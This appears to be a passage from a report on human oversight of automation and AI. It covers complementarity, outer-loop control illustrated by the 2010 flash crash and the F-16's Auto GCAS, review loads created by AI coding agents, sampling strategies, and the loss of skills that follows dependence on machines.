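An explanation may persuade people whether or not it is sound, and feedback lets them check. But the intervals for both feedback conditions include zero, and only 24 comparisons had both feedback and explanations. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

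Feedback can also improve a pair without producing complementarity. In three studies with records of each decision, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing machine when they had informative signals. A person who learns to follow it every time no longer overrides its right answers, so the pair does as well as the machine alone. To do better than the machine, the person must learn which of its answers are wrong. This is hard when the machine rarely errs, and harder still in jobs where the right answer becomes known only months later.

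### What does accuracy leave out?

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object to treating complementarity as the gold standard for human-AI work. Complementarity measures only relative accuracy, so a pair that is right 40% of the time meets the standard if each partner alone is right 30% of the time.

An average can also hide who suffers from the errors. Suppose a reviewer reduces errors from 45 to 30 in 900 applications from a majority group, but increases them from 5 to 12 in 100 applications from a minority group. The reviewer and machine together make 42 errors, compared with 50 for the machine alone, but the minority group's error rate more than doubles. A company that looked only at the total would count this as a success.

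Complementarity also takes time. The reviewer in the earlier table prevented 50 errors in 10,000 decisions when the machine's error rate was 10%. At three minutes per decision, the review takes 500 hours, or 10 hours for each error prevented. That may be worthwhile in cancer screening but not in sorting customer emails.

No one can measure complementarity at the moment of decision either, because the right answer is not yet known. Ferrario and colleagues propose treating a pair's past results as one piece of evidence about its reliability, along with evidence such as how stable its performance is when the system changes. This is sensible, since an update that cuts the machine's error rate from 10% to 1% could turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one.

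Some human contributions can't be scored for accuracy. Margondai and colleagues distinguish the judgment that sets goals from the skill of checking answers. A machine may predict more accurately than any doctor how long a patient will live with and without a harsh treatment, but it is up to the patient to decide whether the extra months are worth the suffering, and a doctor can help them think about it. A more accurate machine reduces the need for a person to check answers much more than the need for a person to set goals.

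People can also gain from a machine without improving its results. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned by self-play, and taught them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters then played better in test positions without the program's help. The experiment did not improve AlphaZero's play, but someone who values human chess would still consider it worthwhile.

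These are good reasons to involve people, but they rarely justify giving a person the final decision on every answer. With a machine that errs 1% of the time, the reviewer in the table adds 445 errors to every 10,000 decisions. If an organisation wants someone to protect fairness, it could show them error rates for each group and let them change the rules or stop the system. If it wants someone to be accountable, that person needs real control over what the machine does, which an approve button may not provide.

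## What can people control when the machine is too fast to follow?

An approve button is even less useful when the machine has acted many times before anyone can press it. Fitts and colleagues cited disoriented pilots who took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling their aircraft. A trading program that acts once every millisecond could act 1,550 times in that time, and neither training nor a better display will close a gap that large.

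Human factors specialists therefore move the person out of the inner loop, where the machine measures and corrects, and into slower outer loops, where the person sets goals and limits, checks results and decides when the machine must stop. Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy parts for its warehouse. A manager tells the agent to keep two weeks' stock, limits its spending to £5,000 a day, checks some of the orders every Friday and sets a rule that halts purchases if a price doubles overnight. The manager doesn't approve individual orders but still controls much of what the agent does.

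In their chapter on human control, Flemisch and colleagues call this indirect control. Under direct control, people respond to events as they happen, as when a driver corrects the steering. Under indirect control, people decide beforehand what the machine will do later, much as rules of engagement set before a battle guide soldiers during it. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that the further ahead people have to decide, and the more complex the situation, the less predictable the result, until most of those involved would no longer call it control.

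Requisite variety shows part of what the person gives up. A supervisor who can only let the machine run or stop it has two responses, so without other help, the nine disturbances in the earlier example would produce at least five different results. The machine has to supply the missing responses. Limits also help, but only against events that someone anticipated when setting them.

Designers can recover some of the lost control by buffering the machine's actions. If the bank holds the agent's payments for an hour before sending them, a slow supervisor has time to cancel one. A supervisor who acts on old readings must also make small corrections, because large ones can make the system swing further each time.

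### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010, US shares were trading too fast for supervisors to follow. On the afternoon of 6 May that year, prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Most of the details here come from *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech about the investigation that an SEC official gave two weeks after the report.

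At 2:32, a large trader began using a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). The program had no limit on price or time. It set its pace by trading volume, which rose as fast traders passed contracts back and forth, so it kept selling quickly while real buyers disappeared. Buy orders covered about 100,000 contracts that morning, 15,000 by 2:40, and only 1,000 about four minutes later. The price fell 5% in five minutes.

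People watching the market had little warning. The gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow, and for most of the afternoon the orders closest to the current price looked normal, but orders further away vanished.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased and prices stabilised, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause probably helped, because prices began to recover then even though the original program was still selling. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 during the recovery.

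But the pause covered only the E-Mini market. While the E-Mini recovered, hundreds of individual shares and funds plunged, some to a penny or less. Some of the firms that usually bought and sold those shares told Berman's team they had withdrawn because they had hit their own risk limits, and many said they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but together they left the market without buyers. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% one minute and 36% the next because nobody would spend about $25 million to buy them at the smaller discount.

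During the crash, firms used many stops of their own, at different times and in different ways, and Berman thought this lack of coordination had made matters worse. Excerpts from the official report in Benzinga's *SEC Report* confirm that no market-wide halt took effect.

New rules at first paused trading in a share on every exchange if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Later rules added bands that keep prices from moving too far. Regulators also lowered the price falls needed to halt the whole market from 10%, 20% and 30% to what the SEC now gives as 7%, 13% and 20%.

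The length of a trading pause determines who can use it. A five-second pause gives trading programs time to submit new orders. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* explains that the five-minute pause for a single stock gives buyers and sellers time to assess the situation.

### A machine that takes over at the last moment

Fighter pilots can also run out of time, and the US Air Force responded by having a machine supervise the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor could only shout at him over the radio to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a climb.

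Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its position and height and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, the system prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it takes over, flies the aircraft to a safe path and returns control.

The designers of the F-16's automatic collision avoidance system gave it three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Not interfering ranks above preventing collisions because fighter pilots have to fly low and dive at targets, and a cautious system would interrupt them constantly. The F-16 had already been through six manual warning systems, and a programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate had not changed. Some warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off, and no warning could save an unconscious pilot.

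In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots since September 2014 (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*), while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 13 (*Auto GCAS*). Both organisations helped to develop the system. Their counts of rescues are also not accident rates, since some of those pilots might have recovered unaided, although the unconscious student almost certainly would not have.

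| Design feature | Share trading on 6 May 2010 | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Separate limits at each firm and exchange | One prediction that the aircraft will hit the ground |
| Protective action | Firms stop trading, which removes buyers | The aircraft rolls upright and climbs |
| Effect on normal work | Firms may stop when the market most needs them | None until the last moment |
| Return of control | Each firm decides when to come back | To the pilot, once the path is safe |
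| Surroundings | Other traders react to what each one does | The ground doesn't react |

Auto GCAS's task was also easier, as the last row shows, because engineers can test a dive at a mountain hundreds of times, while nobody can stage a panic among thousands of traders running their own programs.

The exchange's five-second pause worked much like Auto GCAS. It had a single trigger, acted at machine speed and soon let trading resume. In both cases, people had chosen the trigger and the action in advance and left the timing to the machine. The sell program had no such limit, though a rule to stop selling after a sharp fall in price would not have required fast human judgment.

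### When AI agents outrun their reviewers

AI agents seldom need to work in milliseconds, but they can easily produce more than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

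The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI accounted for only part of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

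| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Human attention had therefore stayed almost constant while the work grew. The company had moved people to an outer loop, more because of the volume of work than by design.

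It is unclear how much harm this did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The evidence is much weaker on whether code that works today will be hard to maintain in two years. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may see smaller gains and less pressure on reviewers.

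Open-source projects show a similar lack of review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, although maintainers may have read some without recording it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no outside review or comment.

However, AI may not be the direct cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared review rates across 224 organisations. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that the gap came from a few very active people whose work got less review.

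### What a sample can and cannot catch

If people can't review everything, they can review a sample. Suppose a company's agents produce 2,000 outputs a day, 1% of them flawed, and a reviewer who spends three minutes on each can check 160 in an eight-hour day. That is 8% of the outputs, so a random sample will contain an average of 1.6 of the 20 flawed ones. Even if the reviewer spots every flaw in the sample, an average of more than 18 flawed outputs will get through each day. On nearly one day in five, the sample will contain no flawed outputs.

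Random sampling therefore misses most individual flaws, but it is a good way to measure how common they are. Over 20 working days, the reviewer checks 3,200 outputs and expects to find 32 flaws. If the agents get worse and the flaw rate doubles, the reviewer can expect to find 64, an increase that is easy to notice. The manager can then slow the agents down or change their instructions. However, the sample has only an 8% chance of including any given disastrous output.

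The reviewer can catch more flaws by checking the riskiest work first. Suppose 200 of the outputs change customers' payments, and these contain 10 of the 20 flaws. If the reviewer spends 140 checks on them and 20 on a random sample of the rest, the expected number of flaws caught rises from 1.6 to about 7. The reviewer will rarely find a flaw in the random sample on a given day, but over time the results can show whether the company has misjudged where the risk lies.

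Changing how the sample is chosen does not create more reviewing time. Checking all 2,000 outputs would take 100 hours a day, so the company must hire about a dozen more reviewers, have the agents produce less, or accept unchecked work. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much work is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes need no human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer look at. This advice is sensible, but their study did not test it.

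### What makes control meaningful?

A sell program without limits can be under its user's effective control, in the sense that it does exactly what the user set it to do. Meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, requires more. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. First, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting or holding back. Second, its actions must trace back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that they are morally responsible for what it does.

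Neither condition requires anyone to act at the critical moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built on a theory of responsibility that Flemisch and colleagues illustrate with a drunk driver. The driver may be too drunk to avoid a crash, but he is still to blame because he chose to drink when he knew he would have to drive. In the same way, someone who sets up a fast machine can be responsible for what it does later. Auto GCAS meets both conditions fairly well, even though it acts without the pilot. It responds to the pilot's reasons for flying low as well as to the danger of a crash, and people who understood it chose and ranked its requirements.

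These conditions don't settle whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful control from one group's point of view and still behave in ways another group finds unacceptable.

Flemisch and colleagues' bow-tie model helps people find who and what decisions were involved in a dangerous event. Safety engineers already draw bow-tie diagrams, with the event at the knot, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The model adds layers around the knot, from the person and machine at an interface out to organisations, societies and the planet. Users can then trace a chain from a law or a budget to what one operator saw on a screen, and from the event to the next law.

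The flash crash fits the diagram well:

| Layer | Before the knot | After the knot |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Narrow price gaps hide the loss of buyers | Staff can't tell real prices from a data fault |
| Firm | One firm sells by program with no limit on price or time | Other firms stop trading, each by its own rules |
| Market | Exchanges have uncoordinated safeguards | A five-second pause halts E-Mini trading, but not trading in shares |
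| Society | Regulators have no combined record of orders | Investigators spend three months assembling data, and new halts follow |

The selling program was not under meaningful control by the first condition, because it couldn't respond to the disappearance of buyers, which was an excellent reason to slow down. The second condition is harder to judge. The missing limits trace back to whoever set up the program at the selling firm, if that person understood what it might do. But nobody chose the combination of that program with dozens of separate pauses. Berman wondered whether trading had become so fast and complex that only the most sophisticated firms could manage their part in it. If he was right, much of the crash can't be traced to anyone who understood it, and the remedy lies with the exchanges and regulators in the outer layers.

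The map does not show how much each cause contributed, and it is much easier to fill in after a disaster than before one. Flemisch and colleagues call it a rough mind map and say that its value will be tested in use, but they report no test of whether it helps designers prevent disasters.

### Does the supervisor only take the blame?

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. By this argument, moving people to an outer loop just gives the company someone to blame.

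Ben Green, whose 2022 critique Wilson and colleagues cite, makes a similar charge against governments. He argues that rules requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm, because the rules assume without evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

The objection is right about many existing jobs, and the reviewer in the sampling example could easily end up in one. If a flawed output costs a customer money, the company might point out that it employs a reviewer. But the reviewer saw only 160 of the day's 2,000 outputs and could not have caught a flaw in the rest. The manager who let the agents produce that many outputs with one reviewer is more like the drunk driver, who made the decisive choice earlier. Outer-loop control should therefore move responsibility, and the power to change the pace and the limits, to the people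 who set them.

The rule that ability, authority, control and responsibility should match applies to supervisors too. Flemisch and colleagues add that people in control need a good understanding of the situation, a workload that is neither too high nor too low, and trust that matches the machine's reliability. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what supervisors can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. A legal duty to appoint an overseer does not by itself ensure that these conditions are met.

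The reviewer needs to be able to recognise a flaw and to open the original records as well as the agent's summary. If output doubles to 4,000 items a day, the company has to add a second reviewer or openly reduce the sample, rather than expect the same person to check each item in half the time.

The reviewer also needs to be able to stop the agents before the damage spreads and leave the system in a safe state. Stopping can itself cause harm, as it did in 2010, when firms that stopped trading made the crash worse. Halting the agents halfway through a batch of payments could leave some customers charged twice. The company should plan and practise a safe shutdown in advance.

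Finally, the reviewer must be free to use their power to stop the agents. If they would lose a bonus or a job for doing so on a busy day, that power is mostly nominal, and whoever set those terms should answer for the flaws that get through.

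## Can people take a task back from a machine?

A reviewer who stops a company's AI agents still needs someone to do the agents' work, which gets harder the longer people have relied on the machine. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) borrows the word "symbiosis" from biology to describe a close partnership between people and computers. Its example is the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the tree, so neither species can survive without the other.

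In 1957, the American psychologist Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. It once took him several hours to convert the results of six experiments to a common scale, and then he saw what he needed to know within seconds. He wanted computers to do this routine work while people set goals, formed hypotheses and judged results.

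Licklider also expected people to handle very rare situations, because many small risks can add up to a large one. If a system has 1,000 possible faults, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on a given day, something will go wrong about one day in ten. But a person who meets each fault only once in decades gets almost no practice handling it. Licklider thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most things and that symbiosis would last until then. He did not discuss how well people would manage without the computer by that point.

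### Riders, centaurs and sheep

Griffith and Greitzer (2007), in *Neo-Symbiosis*, object that the word "symbiosis" suggests two equal partners, and want the person to stay in charge. They argue that someone has to work around any permanent limits computers have, and that if computers have no such limits, people need to be in charge for their own survival. Inga, Ruess and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine Symbiosis*, study machines that are physically coupled to their users, such as powered exoskeletons. They let person and machine swap roles freely during a task, but the person must always be able to switch the machine off. Being able to switch it off is little use to someone who is partway up a flight of stairs and can't stand without the exoskeleton.

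The ability to take a task back separates Flemisch and Baltzer's rider, who can dismount, from their centaur, who can't. Their model starts with two systems that can each cope with the same problem. A person and a sheep, for example, each have some protection against cold. When the person borrows the sheep's wool, it can add to the person's own protection or replace it. If the wool replaces that protection, the person is as warm as before but can no longer do without the wool.

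Flemisch and Baltzer think this happened with clothing, as people gradually lost their fur. That history is doubtful, because genetic evidence suggests that people lost most of their body hair long before they wore clothes. But people do now depend on clothing to get through northern winters.

Handing navigation to a machine is only partly reversible. A driver who has used a navigation system for years can still read road signs, but may have become worse at finding the way. Flemisch and Baltzer consider some losses of this kind harmless. Most people no longer need to ride a horse because they have easier transport. The loss is much more serious for a soldier who has to navigate while an enemy jams the signal.

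They also point out that symbiosis in biology can harm one partner, a possibility most writers on human-machine symbiosis omit. Their examples include phones that exploit their users' data and video games whose makers profit from addiction. In both cases a company gains from the dependence, and a model with only a person and a machine leaves that company out.

### Four conditions for taking a task back

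Flemisch and Baltzer give no test for whether a partnership is reversible. The four conditions below are this report's own synthesis of research on takeovers, and no standards body has adopted them.

| Condition | How to test it | How a driver might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retained skill | Switch the machine off and compare people's work with what they could do before they had it | Steers less accurately after years with a lane-keeping system |
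| Access to information | Check that people can find the information they need, and that they use it | Can't tell why the system has switched itself off |
| Working manual equipment and authority | Have people do the whole task with the manual controls | Sits in a car without a steering wheel |
| Enough time | Measure how long people take to perform well again, and compare this with the time available | Reaches the bend before steering steadily |

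A partnership is reversible for a given task only if it meets all four conditions at the same time. For example, even an excellent driver cannot take over the driving from a car that has no steering wheel.

### Do pilots forget how to fly?

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew with different amounts of automation, and in one part of the test they had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which normally keeps track of the route.

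| Task without the automation | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the assigned course on arrival | 1 in 48 attempts |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude on arrival | 5 in 48 attempts |
| Tuning in a radio beacon | 1 in 16 |
| Setting the final course for landing | 4 in 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 in 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 in 16 |

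The first two rows cover instrument scanning and control of the aircraft. These skills were a little rusty but mostly intact, although only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with all the automation off. The pilots also remembered how to operate the beacon equipment, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one completed the navigation test without an error.

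Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so they couldn't measure how much skill each pilot had lost. The co-pilot, a working 747 pilot helping the researchers, also withheld advice that a co-pilot would give on a real flight. But an older experiment had a baseline and found the same pattern. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculation had deteriorated significantly.

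Pilots can still think about navigation while a computer does it, and they are supposed to check its work. Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that following the computer's work maintains the skill. It could also mean that easily distracted people navigate worse whether or not they have spent years using automation.

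### Do doctors find less without AI?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of that doctor's performance. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The system marked possible growths on the screen, and it was on or off depending on the date.

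Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and AI wasn't the only change. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with an average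 of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might instead have changed their habits.

Two other results in the study support his caution. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, although the difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, AI should have kept the aided rate at least as high as before. The doctors also did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so they still had plenty of practice. A change of habit, such as waiting for the machine to mark something, seems more likely than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI.

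The harm to patients is uncertain too. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination was almost the same in both periods.

A longer study found that adenoma detection without AI did not decline after a centre introduced the technology. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, describes the study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and compared over 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations got better, with and without AI, while the others neither improved significantly nor got worse. The study covered only one centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

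The two studies do not settle whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. Budzyń and two colleagues called the Polish study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials in their reply to published letters about it.

### Skills that people never learn

Both studies tested people who had already learned to work without AI, which beginners may never do. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) worry that trainees who wait for the machine's markings won't learn to look systematically, as good endoscopists do.

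An experiment with programmers found evidence of this problem. In a study reported in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior developers tasks that used a Python library they didn't know. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill someone needs to check an assistant's work. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

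How people used the assistant seemed to matter, since those who asked it to explain things tended to score better than those who just had it write the code. But the participants chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have learned more in any case. The experiment also covered only one short session, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month with the library.

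Employers need to know whether a worker has lost a skill or never learned it, because a rusty pilot can take a refresher course, but someone who never learned to navigate needs the full training. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring results on aircraft handling depend on pilots having mastered it first, and may no longer hold if airlines cut back that training.

An organisation can also lose a skill without any of its members forgetting it. If a tenth of a hospital's doctors leave each year and their replacements have trained only with AI, after ten years about 65% of its doctors will never have learned to work without it. An annual test of the longest-serving doctors would not detect this.

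### Information, equipment and time

People may not look at the right information even when it is available. Casner and colleagues secretly made the altimeter on the pilot's side give false readings and switched off the system that normally warns of such a fault. The other altimeters were correct. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check another altimeter, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 who did check also strayed. Pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar faults.

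Manual equipment can disappear while the skill to use it remains. For example, satellite navigation has made many radio beacons unnecessary, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has been closing some of them. It keeps a smaller network so aircraft that lose the satellite signal can still find an airport. Even equipment that is still available may not work when people need it, as the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 found with their manual trim wheel.

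The best evidence on how long people need to take back a task comes from driving. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers travelling at 70 mph could choose when to respond to a request to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the slowest would have covered about 800 metres before taking over.

Drivers who take over quickly from an automated car don't necessarily drive well. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers given five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those given seven, but generally handled the situation worse. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. A carmaker that measures only how soon drivers touch the wheel will therefore underestimate how much time they need.

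### What an average hides

Some invented numbers show why an organisation may not notice that it is becoming dependent. Suppose a team scores 80 without a machine and 90 with it, and the machine works 99% of the time. After several years, the team's unaided score has dropped to 70. The average is now

0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 70 = 89.8

This is almost 10 points better than before the team had the machine, but during every outage the team does 10 points worse than it did then.

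Keeping the old skill would raise the average only to 89.9. If the team had to spend another 2% of its time working without the machine to stay in practice, the average would fall to 89.7. A manager who looks only at averages would therefore cancel the practice time.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what happens during an outage. If the team writes advertisements, a few poor days a year hardly matter. If it controls air traffic and any score below 75 is dangerous, the average is the wrong measure. Outages also tend to come when the task is hard. A lane-keeping camera is most likely to fail in heavy rain, when steering is hardest, so a driver's unaided score on a dry road will overstate how well they would cope when the camera fails.

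### Moving between levels of automation

People also have to change machines. Through such changes, people, technology and organisations adapt to one another, a process Flemisch and colleagues call human systems migration. Researchers first applied the idea to trains and air traffic control, and Flemisch and colleagues now apply it to cars. They distinguish three directions, which the last column of the table links to the conditions above.

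| Direction | Example | Risk | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | From cruise control to a car that also steers | The driver trusts the car too much | Time: can a driver who has stopped watching the road take over soon enough? |
| Sideways | To another maker's car at the same level | The same function behaves differently | Information: does the driver know where this version fails? |
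| Downward | To a car with less automation | The driver misses help they had come to rely on | Skill: can the driver still do what the old car did for them? |

Reversibility depends mainly on whether people can still do a task when they move to less automation. They don't always choose that move or expect it. Someone who hires a basic car on holiday has at least a moment to think about what it lacks, but a driver whose automation shuts off in a snowstorm has to take over within seconds.

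Sideways moves are easy to overlook because the level of automation stays the same. If an accountant's AI assistant gets a new model overnight, it may make different mistakes that the accountant's usual checks don't catch.

Flemisch and colleagues plan to simulate many such paths through a traffic system to find the ones that make it slower or more dangerous.

### When is dependence acceptable?

Few people would want to go back to plotting every graph by hand, as Licklider did. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call such changes skill reallocation. When a machine reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor with AI might spend less effort on spotting growths and more on reaching the hidden folds of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe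 only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) go further and argue that designers should treat AI as part of a person's own thinking. People have always relied on aids such as writing, and have usually reorganised their mental work instead of becoming less capable. On this view, the danger is unstructured delegation, in which people hand over judgment without deciding what to keep. Gutoreva and colleagues want people to stay responsible for goals and values, and want AI systems to give reasons, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

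This position paper has no experiment of its own, and its division of labour may be hard to maintain. The programmers who learned least with AI were weakest at finding faults, so people who delegate the work may also lose the ability to judge it. A company can also change or withdraw an AI system, which it can't do with writing. Someone who has made the system part of their thinking would then lose something they can't easily replace.

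Still, reversibility isn't always worth preserving. People's dependence on clothing is about as irreversible as any, yet it is quite safe because coats wear out one at a time and many shops sell new ones. A satellite navigation signal, by contrast, can fail for everyone in a region at once. Irreversible dependence is much easier to accept when failures are small and scattered, a replacement is available, or the task can safely wait.

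### What do the remedies cost?

Where a way back is worth having, an organisation can protect it in several ways.

| Remedy | What it protects | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work with the machine off | Skill | Customers or patients may get worse service during practice |
| Simulator practice | Skill, especially for rare failures | Takes staff time, and people may learn only the failures in the programme |
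| Learning without the machine first | Skill that beginners might otherwise never acquire | Training takes longer |
| Closer monitoring of the machine | Skill and awareness of the situation | People find it hard to watch a machine that seldom fails |
| Manual controls and separate instruments | Equipment and information | Money for equipment that is rarely used |
| Earlier warnings or a safe stop | Time | Some failures give no warning, and some tasks can't stop |
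| A second, independent machine | Service during an outage | Both may fail for the same reason, and people get even less practice |

Working with the machine off is the most direct remedy for fading skills, but it can be hard to justify in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that is right, for every 100 patients examined without AI, about eight more would leave with all their adenomas undetected. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the true gain is smaller, because the doctors in those trials may have become worse at working without AI.

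A doctor could instead search first and then switch the AI on for a second look. Patients would benefit from both searches, though the examination would take longer. But the doctor may search less well the first time if they know that help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues mention a mammography experiment in which detection fell significantly when readers expected AI support.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. This can reveal a decline across a department, but it is a poor way to find the individual doctors who need practice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in Poland, a hospital would need about 820 examinations from before AI was introduced and another 820 from after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 and 34 each. Hospitals could find the doctors who need practice much faster by testing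 them on a simulator with known growths.

Not everyone needs to keep every skill. A company could train a few people to do the work by hand and let the rest depend on the machine, as long as the specialists can arrive in time and handle the load. That might suit an accounts department, which can wait until the next morning, but it would not help a driver whose car can suddenly no longer detect its lane, because the driver has to take over immediately.

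## How is this built into the development of a real system?

Manual controls, practice time and trained stand-ins are much cheaper to provide if someone asks for them before the engineers settle the design. Human systems integration (HSI) makes asking early somebody's job, and its practitioners divide the human side of the project into domains.

Take the earlier example of a program that helps air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Suppose the program proposes turns and, if the controller allows it, sends them to the pilots. The US Department of Defense's HSI page lists seven domains, which would apply to the program as follows.

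| Domain | What the team has to settle |
|---|---|
| Manpower | How many controllers each shift needs, with and without the assistant |
| Personnel | What experience and aptitudes they need |
| Training | How they learn to work with the assistant, and how they stay able to work without it |
| Human factors engineering | How they see what the assistant plans and overrule it |
| Safety and occupational health | What a wrong turn could cause, and how long quiet shifts affect controllers |
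| Force protection and survivability | How staff stay safe and keep working during an attack |
| Habitability | Whether light, noise and temperature suit the work |

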